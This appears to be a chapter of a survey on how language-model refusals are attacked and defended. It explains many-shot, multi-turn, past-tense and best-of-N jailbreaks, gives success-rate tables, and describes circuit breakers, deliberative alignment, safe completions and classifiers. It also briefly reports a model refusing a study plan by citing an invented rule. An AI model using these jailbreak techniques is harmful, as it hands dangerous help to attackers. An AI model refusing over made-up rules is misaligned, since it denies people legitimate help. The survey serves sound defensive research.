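In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot tried to limit the hacking ability of a very large open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company announced the curbs together with the model, amid growing fears that more autonomous AI would accelerate hacking. Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training data before publishing the parameters, which it promised to do by 4 November. Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%.

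With the cut, the model failed 19% of the test instead of 9.5%. Its score still rose 48 points from the 33% of the previous model, Kimi K3. Without the cut it would have risen 57.5 points, so the cut removed about a sixth of the gain. Much of the remaining gain probably came from general improvements in programming and reasoning, which Moonshot had strong reasons to keep.

Moonshot's measure may also differ from the filtering that O'Brien and colleagues tested. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes the model as built on the same base as Kimi K3, with most of the changes made in the later stages of training. If Moonshot removed the material only from those stages, the base would still contain whatever it had learned about cyberattacks from its original training text. O'Brien and colleagues found resistance to tampering in models that were never trained on the filtered material. A lower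 score on a hacking test doesn't show how much further training someone would need to recover the lost 9.5 points.

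## 2024 and 2025: long conversations, repeated attempts and new ways to train refusal

People who use a model through a company's service can't retrain it the way the owner of an open-weight model can, but they can choose how much text to send and how often to try. In 2024 researchers showed that a model that refuses a plain request nearly every time might answer it at the end of a very long prompt, or after many rewordings. Developers and researchers responded with new kinds of training. One disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful text, another teaches the model to reason about written rules before it answers, and a third rewards answers based on their content.

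### Very long prompts

At the start of 2023, a model could take in about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay. A year later, some models could take in a million or more, the length of several long novels. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) describes an attack this growth made possible. The researchers filled a prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant answered harmful questions, then added the request they wanted answered. With a handful of examples, the model still refused. They tested up to 256 examples, and beyond a certain number, Claude 2.0 gave harmful responses more often as examples were added.

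The attack exploits in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from its prompt without any change to its parameters. Users rely on this ability when they show a model three invoices in the layout they like and ask for a fourth. Anthropic found that performance on harmless tasks improves with the number of examples along the same kind of curve as the attack, a power law. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) reproduced the curve on a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters. If $p_n$ is the probability that the model gives a particular harmful answer after $n$ examples, then roughly

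$$-\log p_n \approx C\,n^{-\alpha}.$$

The constant $C$ reflects how unlikely the answer is after one example, and $\alpha$ reflects how quickly further examples make it more likely. If $C = 10$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the probability of the answer is about 0.005% after one example, 8% after 16 and 54% after 256. A developer who tested this model with only a few examples would think it was safe.

Anthropic tried fine-tuning the model to refuse prompts of this kind. The attack then needed more examples, but the harmful responses eventually appeared, as if the training had raised $C$ without changing the shape of the curve. The theorem by Wolf and colleagues similarly implies that making bad behaviour rarer only lengthens the prompt an attacker needs. Checking and modifying prompts before they reached the model worked better, and in one case cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%. A shorter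 limit on prompt length would have stopped the attack entirely, but Anthropic did not want to take long inputs away from its users. It warned other developers before publishing, and said it had added safeguards to its own systems.

*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* notes that the weakness appeared in models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Meta, and attributes it to size and long context windows in general. Attacks on larger models often needed fewer examples, which Anthropic thinks may be because larger models are better at in-context learning. Greater ability made the models easier to attack, as it had with encoded requests in 2023.

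### What the examples change inside the model

In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put more and more examples in front of the same harmful request. They recorded the activations of a Llama and a Qwen model at the last token and compared them with the activations for ordinary harmful and harmless requests. After one example, the activations lay among those for harmful requests. After two, four and eight, they moved steadily towards those for harmless requests, and after 16 they had crossed to the harmless side.

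The researchers interpret this drift as a temporary form of fine-tuning. If someone trained the model slightly on the $N$ examples, the activations $Z$ for a request $x$ would change by approximately

$$\Delta Z(x) \approx -\eta\,J(x)\,\frac{g_1+\dots+g_N}{N},$$

where $g_i$ is the direction of change in the parameters that would raise the training loss on example $i$ fastest, $J(x)$ describes how the activations respond to small changes in the parameters, and $\eta$ sets the size of the training step. They argue that reading the examples has a similar effect, which lasts only as long as the prompt. If so, a user of a hosted model can get something like the harmful fine-tuning that strips refusals from an open-weight model. The derivation assumes small, smooth changes. It also averages over the examples instead of adding them up, so it explains the direction of the drift better than its growth.

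Chen and colleagues use the same idea for a defence. The service adds one fixed example of a harmful request and a refusal after the user's input. They report that this substantially reduced the success of four published attacks, two based on long prompts and two on conversations, on models that included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They suggest that the example moves the activations at the user's request back towards refusal. That can't be quite right for a model that processes text from left to right, because the example comes after the request. The example probably affects the later activations, from which the model begins its answer.

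### Escalation over several turns

An attacker can also build up context over a real conversation. *SoK* describes multi-round attacks as gradually steering a model, using context from earlier turns. Five of the 34 attack methods it lists are multi-round, and they need only ordinary chat access.

Suppose a user talks with an assistant about the history of soft drinks, then about what gives the Calder & Finch syrup its taste, and finally asks, "And how much of each?" The model may already have named most of the ingredients in its earlier answers, but a safeguard that checks each message separately finds nothing to flag, because the final question breaks no rule by itself.

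The model processes the whole conversation, so it has the information it needs to refuse, but its refusal training may have included few conversations like this one. The exchanges that Anthropic's red team recorded in 2022, for instance, usually lasted one to four turns. The model's earlier answers also serve as examples in the prompt, so after three helpful replies on a subject, a refusal would break the pattern. In the analysis by Wolf and colleagues, an attacker has to outweigh any refusals the model has already given, so an attacker who never provokes one has less to overcome.

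Checking the whole conversation helps, but deciding when to refuse is still hard, because many harmless conversations also move from the general to the specific as people learn about a subject. A stricter safeguard would have to identify the turn at which the details add up to something it should withhold, and it would interrupt some students and hobbyists.

### A change of tense

Refusal can also fail on a single short message. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, took 100 harmful requests and had another model rewrite each as a question about the past. They made 20 attempts per request and counted a success if any attempt got a harmful answer. The table gives success rates as judged by GPT-4, except in one column, which uses a stricter judge, Llama 3 70B.

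| Model | Direct request | Past tense | Past tense, stricter judge | Future tense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8 billion) | 0% | 27% | 9% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 25% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 47% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 65% | 61% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 78% | 50% | 56% |
| R2D2 | 23% | 98% | 56% | 94% |

This is another case of mismatched generalisation, more surprising than ciphers or rare languages because the requests stayed in plain English. The researchers suggest that models treat questions about the past as questions about history, or that the refusal examples contained more requests about the future. The attack was less successful for harassment, disinformation and sexual content, perhaps because certain words mark such requests as harmful in any tense.

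The developers of R2D2, a research model, trained it to resist machine-searched gibberish, but that training evidently did little against requests reworded in the past tense. GPT-4o has a similar gap. By the stricter judge, gibberish prepared on another model succeeded on 47% of requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo and only 1% with GPT-4o. But GPT-4o was more vulnerable than GPT-3.5 Turbo to the past tense, apparently because OpenAI had defended it against the known gibberish attack and did not yet know about this one.

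The gap was easy to close with fine-tuning. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on past-tense versions of half the requests, each paired with a refusal, and tested it on the other half. When refusals made up 2% of the training data, the attack's success rate fell from 74% to 24%. At 5%, it fell to zero. However, refusals of harmless requests on similar topics rose from 3% to 6% and then to 22%, and when refusals made up 30% of the data, the model refused 61% of the harmless requests. The researchers expect more data to improve this tradeoff.

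### Why persistence pays

Part of the success in the past-tense experiment came from trying 20 times. Models usually pick their tokens at random according to the computed probabilities, so the same request can get a refusal once and an answer the next time. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

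If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is $1-(1-p)^n$. At $p = 1\%$, this is 63% for 100 attempts and 95% for 300. A model that refuses 99 times in 100 therefore offers little protection against someone who can keep asking. Limiting the number of attempts reduces the risk. If $p$ is one in 10,000, the chance of at least one success is 1% with 100 attempts, but 63% with 10,000.

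GPT-4o gave a harmful answer to 57% of the past-tense requests on the first attempt. If every attempt on every request had that chance of success, three attempts would have succeeded on 92% of the requests, but 20 attempts succeeded on only 88%. For many models, the success rate began to level off after about ten attempts. The 57% is an average over requests that differ greatly, since some succeeded almost immediately and others hardly ever did.

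This difference always makes the single-rate formula overestimate how often attacks succeed. Suppose half of all requests succeed 2% of the time per attempt and the other half never do. The average is 1%, so the formula predicts that 100 attempts per request will succeed on 63% of requests, but the actual figure is 43%. A failed attempt also suggests that the request is one of the harder ones and that the next attempt will probably fail too.

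### The best-of-N curve

Best-of-N jailbreaking automatically submits many random variations of a refused request. Hughes and colleagues introduced the method in 2024. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) reports that they found its success rate follows a power law in the number of attempts. In one common form of this law, the share of requests still unanswered after $N$ attempts is proportional to $N^{-\nu}$. If $\nu$ were 0.5, making a hundred times as many attempts would reduce that share to a tenth of its previous value.

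No single request produces such a curve. With a fixed $p$, the chance of still having no answer falls exponentially. The power law comes from averaging over requests. Suppose that the number of hard requests, those with a small $p$, is proportional to $p^{a-1}$. The share still unanswered is then proportional to

$$\int (1-p)^N\,p^{a-1}\,dp \;\approx\; \int e^{-Np}\,p^{a-1}\,dp \;\propto\; N^{-a}.$$

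As $N$ grows, the easier requests drop out and the remaining ones get harder, which slows the decline. Feng and colleagues gave an account of this form in 2026. In another account that year, Halder and colleagues found that the power law eventually becomes an exponential.

Biroli argues that the power law was never exact. His model borrows from the physics of glass, in which a particle has to escape over barriers of random height. The probability that variation $a$ of request $b$ gets a harmful answer is

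$$p_{b,a} = \min\!\big(1,\; e^{-\alpha_b-\eta_{b,a}/T}\big).$$

Here $\alpha_b$ is a barrier specific to the request, $\eta_{b,a}$ is a second barrier that changes at random with each variation, and $T$ is the temperature, which sets how randomly the model picks tokens. Five numbers per model describe how the barriers are distributed. Answers to the same variation share one value of $\eta_{b,a}$, which is another reason attempts are not independent.

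In this statistical model, extremely hard requests are rarer than a power law requires, so the exponent $\nu$ rises with more attempts. Biroli measured a rise from 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 at several hundred on a Qwen language model with 3 billion parameters. After fitting the statistical model on up to 100 variations per request, he predicted how many requests the language model would still refuse after up to 10,000. His predictions were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.7 to 2 for the account by Feng and colleagues. A developer who fits a power law to a short test would therefore overestimate how many requests the language model would still refuse in a longer one.

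According to Biroli, the switch to an exponential happens because the test set is small. Once nearly all 400 requests have been answered, the average depends on the single hardest one. This explanation seems convincing, since the switch came earlier in smaller subsets of the requests.

The predictive model has been tested only on five open-weight language models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Most of the variations were random changes to the numbers that represent the input text, which users of a hosted service can't make, although the predictive model also fitted the results of random changes to characters. The success rates depend heavily on the judge. When people checked a sample of answers that the main automatic judge had marked as harmful, they agreed with it on only 14% of them. With a stricter judge, which people agreed with 79% of the time, the predictions were about as accurate,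 but up to 43 of the 400 requests never got a harmful answer.

### Circuit breakers

The usual response to a new attack had been to add examples of refusing it to the training data, as Andriushchenko and Flammarion did for requests rephrased in the past tense. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid having to train against each new attack. An attack succeeds only if the model produces the harmful answer, however the request is disguised, so they trained models to become incoherent when they start producing one.

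The method needs one set of harmful answers and one set of text that the model should process as before, such as ordinary conversations and, for a model that already refuses well, examples of correct refusals. For such a model, the researchers removed the harmful requests from the first set and kept only the answers, because a request would have triggered refusal and they wanted to target the processing that takes place after refusal fails.

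They then trained a copy of the model while keeping the original for comparison. Writing $h$ for the activations of the original and $h'$ for those of the copy, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = c_s\,\max\!\big(0,\cos(h(x_s),h'(x_s))\big) + c_r\,\lVert h(x_r)-h'(x_r)\rVert_2,$$

where $x_s$ is a harmful text and $x_r$ one to preserve. At the start, the two models are identical, so the cosine similarity is 1. Training pushes it towards 0, which turns the copy's activations for harmful text at right angles to the original ones. The second term penalises any change in how the copy processes the other texts. Its weight $c_r$ starts at zero and rises until the two terms count equally.

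The researchers tested two small open-weight models and compared the Mistral model with R2D2. The figures are attack success rates:

| Attack | Mistral | R2D2 | Mistral, circuit breakers | Llama 3 | Llama 3, circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 16.5% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| Ready-made jailbreak prompts | 77.4% | 14.2% | 6.8% | 8.3% | 0% |
| Machine-searched gibberish | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
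| Prompts developed by another model | 85.8% | 68.7% | 17.5% | 17.4% | 2.1% |
| Supplied start of the answer | 95.0% | 46.9% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| Average of ten tests | 76.7% | 31.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% |

R2D2 defended best against the gibberish it had trained against and poorly against prompts developed by another model. Circuit breakers worked against all the attacks without training on any of them, and general ability scores fell by less than 1%. They greatly reduced the success of attacks that supply the opening of the answer. This fits the purpose of the method, because such an attack gets past a refusal at the start of an answer but not a disruption in the middle.

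Over-refusal increased on ordinary conversations from the WildChat collection, with refusals rising from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama 3. XSTest would have been a harder test, but the researchers had used it as training data. The protection also carried over better to kinds of harm that more closely resembled the training examples. Developers therefore still have to anticipate which answers are harmful, though they no longer have to anticipate the requests.

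The team also tried a simpler alternative that leaves the model unchanged and uses a small detector to monitor its activations, stopping the answer when they look harmful. With a similar rate of over-refusal, this cut the average attack success rate for Llama 3 over five tests from 32.6% to 6.8%, compared with 3.1% for circuit breakers. The attacks were not designed to get past the detector, so the comparison may overstate how well the detector works.

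### Deliberative alignment

OpenAI took a different approach with its o-series models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The approach, deliberative alignment, teaches the model the text of the developer's rules. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) attributes earlier failures to refusal training that made models respond at once, even to difficult requests, and infer the rules from examples. Constitutional AI used written principles to shape the training labels, but it did not teach the model the text of those principles.

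Training starts with a reasoning model that has learned only to be helpful. For each request in a safety dataset, OpenAI adds the relevant rules to the prompt and has a model reason and answer. Another model, which also has the rules, filters out poor examples. OpenAI then deletes the rules from the prompts and fine-tunes the reasoning model on the remaining requests, reasoning and answers, so it has to recall the rules itself. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards answers that a reward model judges to follow the rules. The method doesn't require people to write or label example answers.

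For the syrup, the rules might forbid sharing leaked trade secrets and allow discussion of published ingredients. A model that has learned this rule can apply it to phrasings it has never encountered, whereas a model trained only on refusals has to infer the boundary from examples. In OpenAI's demonstration, o1 decodes an encoded request in its reasoning, identifies it as an attempt to trick the model, works through the policy and refuses. Decoding may explain o1-mini's resistance to ciphers, because it turns an unfamiliar input into plain language, where refusal training works best.

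In its system card for o1, OpenAI (2024) compares the model with GPT-4o:

| Test | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult forbidden requests: no unsafe answer | 71.3% | 92% |
| Toxic conversations from real users: no unsafe answer | 94.5% | 98% |
| XSTest: harmless requests answered | 92.4% | 94% |
| Forbidden requests with images: no unsafe answer | 99% | 96% |
| Harmless requests with images: answered | 48% | 96% |

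With text, o1 was both safer than GPT-4o and slightly less prone to over-refusal, whereas earlier methods had usually improved one while worsening the other. With images, it was slightly less safe but much less prone to over-refusal. OpenAI also reports that o1 resisted known jailbreaks much better than GPT-4o, especially on a test that counts only the most effective tenth of the techniques for each request. The two models differ in more than their safety training, so the table can't show how much of the gain came from that training.

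Reasoning can also produce new kinds of over-refusal. OpenAI describes a case in which a user asked for help with a study plan for a university application. In its reasoning, the model cited a nonexistent rule against academic cheating, and it refused.

*Don't Command, Cultivate* (2024) independently compared o1 with GPT-4o. Of 20 harmful requests written to deceive a model, o1 responded safely to 17 and GPT-4o to 13. Of 20 harmless requests written in the same way, o1 refused two and GPT-4o none. With so few requests, either difference could be due to chance.

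The past-tense experiment is a harder test, and o1-preview did little better on it than GPT-4o. Andriushchenko and Flammarion noticed a pattern in the successful attacks. The summary of the model's reasoning described the request as possibly harmful, but then wrongly treated it as acceptable because it was about history. The answers were often less specific than those of other models, however, and some would not have helped an attacker much. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's 78% success rate does not distinguish vague answers from detailed ones.

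Others have copied the approach on a small scale. In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues fine-tuned open reasoning models on 1,000 examples of reasoning about safety policies. Safety scores improved by 40% on average, and reasoning ability fell by about 1.1%.

### Safe completions

The vague answers from o1-preview point to a weakness in making a model either comply or refuse. Whether an answer does harm depends on its details, and a model can often help without giving the dangerous ones. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI built this idea into the training of GPT-5. In one example, the older o3 model refused a request for technical details about igniting a firework material, but answered fully when the same request was worded like an engineering exercise. Refusal training had taught o3 to judge the user's apparent intent,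 which a user can change by rewording the request.

The new method keeps the first stage of deliberative alignment, but the example answers now come in three kinds. The model answers harmless requests directly. It gives general, non-operational guidance where the details would be dangerous, and where even that would be unsafe, it declines, briefly explains why and suggests an alternative. In the reinforcement learning stage, each answer gets a reward

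$$r = h \cdot s,$$

where $s$ measures safety and $h$ helpfulness, both from 0 to 1. An answer can score well on helpfulness by doing what the user asked or by offering something else of use. With made-up scores, four answers to a request for the Calder & Finch recipe might compare as follows:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full recipe | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| The ingredients, with vague quantities | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
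| How such syrups are made, with a published homemade recipe | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| A bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

Because the scores are multiplied, no amount of helpfulness can make up for a seriously unsafe answer. A bare refusal is safe but scores close to zero, so training pushes the model toward safe answers that are more helpful. OpenAI also changed the test in its policy on wrongdoing from whether the user wanted instructions to whether the answer would make harm materially easier. If the user states an intention to do harm, the model should refuse even when the information would otherwise be allowed.

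Yuan and colleagues compared GPT-5 with o3, and also compared two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. They used about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users, and a reasoning model graded the answers. GPT-5 was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 points on malicious ones. When only the safety training differed, safety improved on dual-use prompts and stayed about the same on malicious ones, with a small decline for malicious requests about wrongdoing. This suggests that much of GPT-5's advantage on malicious prompts came from improvements other than its safety training.

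The unsafe answers also became less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, graders rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. People who had not seen OpenAI's policy reached similar conclusions on 2,000 prompts about wrongdoing. In the controlled comparison, they rated 90% of the new version's answers safe and 87% of the old version's. They found the new version more helpful in 53% of cases and the old one in 30%.

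The study measures over-refusal indirectly, through helpfulness. Among safe answers, helpfulness rose slightly for harmless and dual-use prompts. For malicious prompts, it rose by more than a point on a four-point scale, mostly because explanations and alternatives replaced bare refusals. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a broader move in this direction and tries to make refusals more constructive without changing which requests a model refuses.

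These prompts came from everyday use, and most of their writers were probably not determined attackers. Judging the answer should help against disguised requests, since harmful instructions are still harmful inside a story. It helps less against gradual escalation, where a user collects one acceptable piece of information per turn. Every answer can then get a high safety score even though the conversation as a whole reveals too much.

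### Re-testing with adaptive attacks

In 2025, Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 defences, including circuit breakers. Zou and colleagues had reported average attack success rates below 10% against circuit breakers on HarmBench, a public collection of requests. Nasr and colleagues used an automated attack that learned from the protected model's responses, and it succeeded on 100% of the HarmBench requests. They checked the successes by hand, so errors by an automatic judge do not explain the result.

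Nasr and colleagues group circuit breakers with defences that train on known attacks, which is slightly unfair because the method trains on harmful answers and was meant to work against any attack. But it still learns from a fixed set of examples, and an attacker with enough attempts can look for a harmful answer that the model processes differently from those examples. In image recognition, the only training that gave meaningful robustness searched for new attacks while the model was learning, and it protected only against the kinds of attack included in that search.

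Several of the researchers work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, companies that build these safeguards. They recommend that companies give human testers full details of every defence, and that researchers try to break their own defences by hand before publishing them. Deliberative alignment and safe completions were not among the 12 defences. The evidence for them comes mostly from OpenAI's tests on known jailbreaks and everyday prompts, which don't show how well they would resist an attack designed for them.

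Researchers still often test defences on known attacks. In *TERM*, Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present a defence that adjusts a model's internal processing while it answers. They report that, averaged over seven published kinds of attack, it stopped at least 97% of attacks on two of their three main models. Circuit breakers also looked strong at first on similar averages.

Human attackers can change their approach after a refusal, an advantage that automated tests often miss. On a selected set of defences and tasks, participants in the competition run by Nasr and colleagues collectively succeeded every time, while automated search succeeded 69% of the time. The participants were attempting prompt injections, so the result applies only indirectly to people who coax a model over many turns. Zou and colleagues had limited their claim for circuit breakers to single-turn conversations, so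 it does not cover attacks in which a person keeps trying as context accumulates.

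## 2025 and 2026: classifiers that check requests and answers

A company that runs a model on its own servers can back up the model's trained refusals with safety classifiers. In January 2025 Anthropic published a classifier system designed to withstand deliberate attack. By 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI used classifiers against the misuse they feared most, such as seeking help with biological weapons or serious cyberattacks.

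### Why trained refusal was not enough

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with ordinary safety training on 5,681 disguised requests about chemical weapons. It blocked 14% of them and let 86% through, a failure rate that a developer might tolerate for rude jokes but not for weapons.

The researchers argue that to build such a weapon, someone without scientific training would need a model to answer nearly every question that came up. The answers would have to be detailed enough to act on, and reliable, because a novice can't check them. A universal jailbreak provides all of this, so the researchers focused more on preventing universal jailbreaks than on blocking single answers.

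A separate classifier suits this aim because the developer can train it on a few dangerous subjects without making the main model more likely to refuse requests about other subjects. The developer can also retrain the classifier when a new attack appears.

### Written rules and invented examples

Like Constitutional AI, the method starts from a written constitution, but uses it to train the classifiers rather than the assistant. The constitution describes what to block, such as purifying restricted chemicals, and what to allow, such as explaining high-school chemistry or listing common medicines. For the Calder & Finch syrup, it might block the quantities in the secret recipe but allow the ingredients printed on the bottle.

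The researchers then generated training examples from the rules. A model trained only to be helpful wrote requests in every category, followed by harmful and harmless answers to each. Software translated these examples, paraphrased them or put them inside known jailbreaks. A language model also wrote new attacks based on descriptions of published ones. The researchers added a large pool of harmless requests and answers so that the classifiers would learn what ordinary use looks like. Larger classifiers, more training data and more kinds of variation all improved accuracy.

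A developer can change what the classifiers block by editing the rules and repeating the process. Anthropic did this for the August 2026 update to Fable 5's biology safeguards. Over several weeks, it rewrote the rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and retrained the classifier on new data.

### Stopping an answer partway through

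Sharma and colleagues built a system with one classifier for requests and another for answers. Users expect answers to appear word by word, so the answer classifier has to work quickly. It produces a new score after every token, and the service cuts the answer off as soon as a score passes a set threshold.

Each training example is a complete answer of $T$ tokens with a label $y$, which is 1 if the answer as a whole is harmful and 0 if it isn't. After $t$ tokens, the classifier predicts a probability $p_t$ that the whole answer will turn out to be harmful. Training minimises

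$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{text}} - \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\,y\log p_t + (1-y)\log(1-p_t)\big].$$

The sum penalises wrong predictions at every position. The term $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{text}}$, weighted by $\lambda$, is the usual loss for predicting the next token. It keeps the classifier from drifting too far from ordinary language modelling. During training, the researchers gradually replaced $p_t$ with the highest prediction so far, because in use a single high score permanently stops the answer.

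Suppose an answer about the syrup begins with the company's history, then lists ingredients, and then starts on quantities. The classifier might estimate the probability of harm at 2% during the history, 15% during the ingredients, and 80% once the quantities begin. If the threshold for stopping the answer is 50%, the user would see the history and the ingredients but little of the rest.

A classifier's protection also depends on the software around it. In a test of the system, one apparent universal jailbreak relied on a bug that let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

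### Results from two different systems

Sharma and colleagues reported two main results, which come from different versions of the system:

| | Prototype | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons |
| Test | Over 3,000 hours of attacks by people | 5,681 prepared jailbreak attempts |
| Result | No universal jailbreak | Over 95% blocked |
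| Effect on ordinary use | Refused about 44% of traffic | Refused 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers |

To test the prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to a bounty programme, and about 183 took an active part. They tried to get answers to ten questions, for rewards of up to $15,000 per report. The researchers estimated the total effort at 4,720 hours (range roughly 3,200 to 7,400), based on usage logs and participants' own reports of their hours, which may be too high.

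An answer counted as a success if it had at least half as much relevant detail as an answer from a model without safeguards. None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, though nine succeeded on more than six. When the researchers required full detail, no report succeeded on more than five. Many of the high-scoring answers were long and full of ordinary technical detail, so the grading probably overstated how much harmful information the participants obtained.

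However, a service that refused 44% of its traffic would be useless. The later version was practical and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model, but nobody had spent thousands of hours attacking it. The prepared attempts included kinds of attack that weren't in the training data, which makes the 95% figure more meaningful, but a human attacker would also have adapted to the classifiers.

In a smaller experiment, the researchers compared the layers directly by replaying a tenth of the participants' prompts against several set-ups. The attacks succeeded about 16% of the time on a model without safety training and 14% on one with it. Adding the request classifier reduced the rate to 2%, and adding both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%. The 16% figure is low because participants had often changed the questions so much that even the model without safety training didn't give the harmful details.

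Sharma and colleagues also estimated how much partial success would help an attacker. Their estimate assumes a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step of a longer process, because the best participant got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. The chance of getting detailed answers at every step is then $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%, for ten steps and about 0.004% for twenty. The calculation treats the steps as independent and equally difficult. A real attacker could fill some gaps from textbooks or another jailbreak, so the true benefit of the classifiers is probably smaller.

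### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic later let testers attack a practical version of the two-classifier system. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that they found four universal jailbreaks, which took an average of 27 hours each to find by the testers' own account. The underlying weakness was that the answer classifier checked each answer without the request, which was sometimes needed to interpret it.

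The researchers therefore replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it. This "exchange classifier" was harder to break but cost 50% more to run. To reduce the cost, they used a cheaper classifier to check every exchange and pass only suspicious ones to a better classifier. A false alarm at the first stage only leads to a second check, so the first stage can be set to flag exchanges readily.

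In the final version, the first stage is a linear detector that reads the activations of the model it protects. That model has already computed these numbers, so the detector adds little computation. In an example based on Google's Gemma models, such a detector needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

Training this detector raises a difficulty that the 2025 system also faced. Many harmful answers begin innocently. If two answers share the same opening and only one turns harmful, ordinary training pushes the prediction for that opening towards 50%, although the opening itself is harmless. Cunningham and colleagues gave each position in the text a weight

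$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_s e^{\bar z_s/\tau}},$$

where $\bar z_t$ is the detector's score at token $t$, averaged over the last 16 tokens, and $\tau$ sets how strongly the weights favour high scores. With $\tau = 1$ and scores of −4, −4 and 4 at three positions, the last position gets over 99.9% of the weight. The detector can thus score a harmless opening as harmless at almost no penalty, provided that it recognises the harm later. In a harmless conversation, the same weights heavily penalise any confident false alarm.

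When the detector raises an alarm, the final score combines its judgement with that of a separate classifier. The two tended to make different mistakes, and together they stopped more attacks than either did alone or than two separate classifiers did together. The researchers compared four systems, counting a jailbreak as high-risk if it answered more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail of an unprotected model:

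| System | Testers' queries | High-risk jailbreaks | Running cost, relative to first system | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Detector, then exchange classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

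The clearest improvement is that the newer system needs less computation. The evidence that it is more robust is weaker, because testers found so few high-risk jailbreaks and because the researchers changed the questions and payments between some of the tests. At the first system's rate, testers would have found an average of about 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks in 198,000 queries, but they would still have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance.

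The drop in refusals is also smaller than it first appears. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but the older design refused only 0.073% in their own comparison.

Testers in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreak for the last two systems, despite an estimated 1,736 hours of work on the final one. But experts outside the programme broke the third system with substantial effort and automated tools, so a bounty programme can miss universal jailbreaks.

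### Choosing a threshold

Any classifier that gives scores needs a threshold, and harmful requests are so rare that even a good threshold produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful. A classifier catches 95 of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. That 0.5% comes to about 5,000 harmless requests, so the share of blocks that are mistakes is

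$$\frac{5{,}000}{5{,}000+95}\approx 98\%.$$

A different threshold would change both numbers. With made-up figures for a lenient and a strict setting, the choice might look like this:

| Threshold | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests blocked | Share of blocks that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 80 | 500 | 86% |
| Middle | 95 | 5,000 | 98% |
| Strict | 99 | 50,000 | 99.8% |

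Moving from lenient to middle catches 15 more harmful requests and blocks 4,500 more harmless ones, or 300 for each extra harmful request caught. Moving from middle to strict catches only four more harmful requests and blocks over 11,000 more harmless ones for each.

Whether that price is worth paying depends on how much worse a missed harmful request is than a needless block. If a request has a probability $p$ of being harmful, a miss costs $L$ and a needless block costs $c$, the developer should block when $pL > (1-p)c$, or

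$$p > \frac{c}{c+L}.$$

If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a needless block, the developer should block anything with more than about a 0.1% chance of being harmful. In the example, the middle setting is better at that ratio, and the strict setting is better if a miss is 100,000 times as bad. So a developer may have chosen well even if most of the requests it blocks are harmless, although the people who sent them bear much of the burden.

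Developers often set a limit on false alarms and then catch as much harmful content as they can within it. For the later version of their classifiers, Sharma and colleagues allowed refusals to rise by at most half a percentage point on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, and by at most five points on a test of harmless requests that sound harmful.

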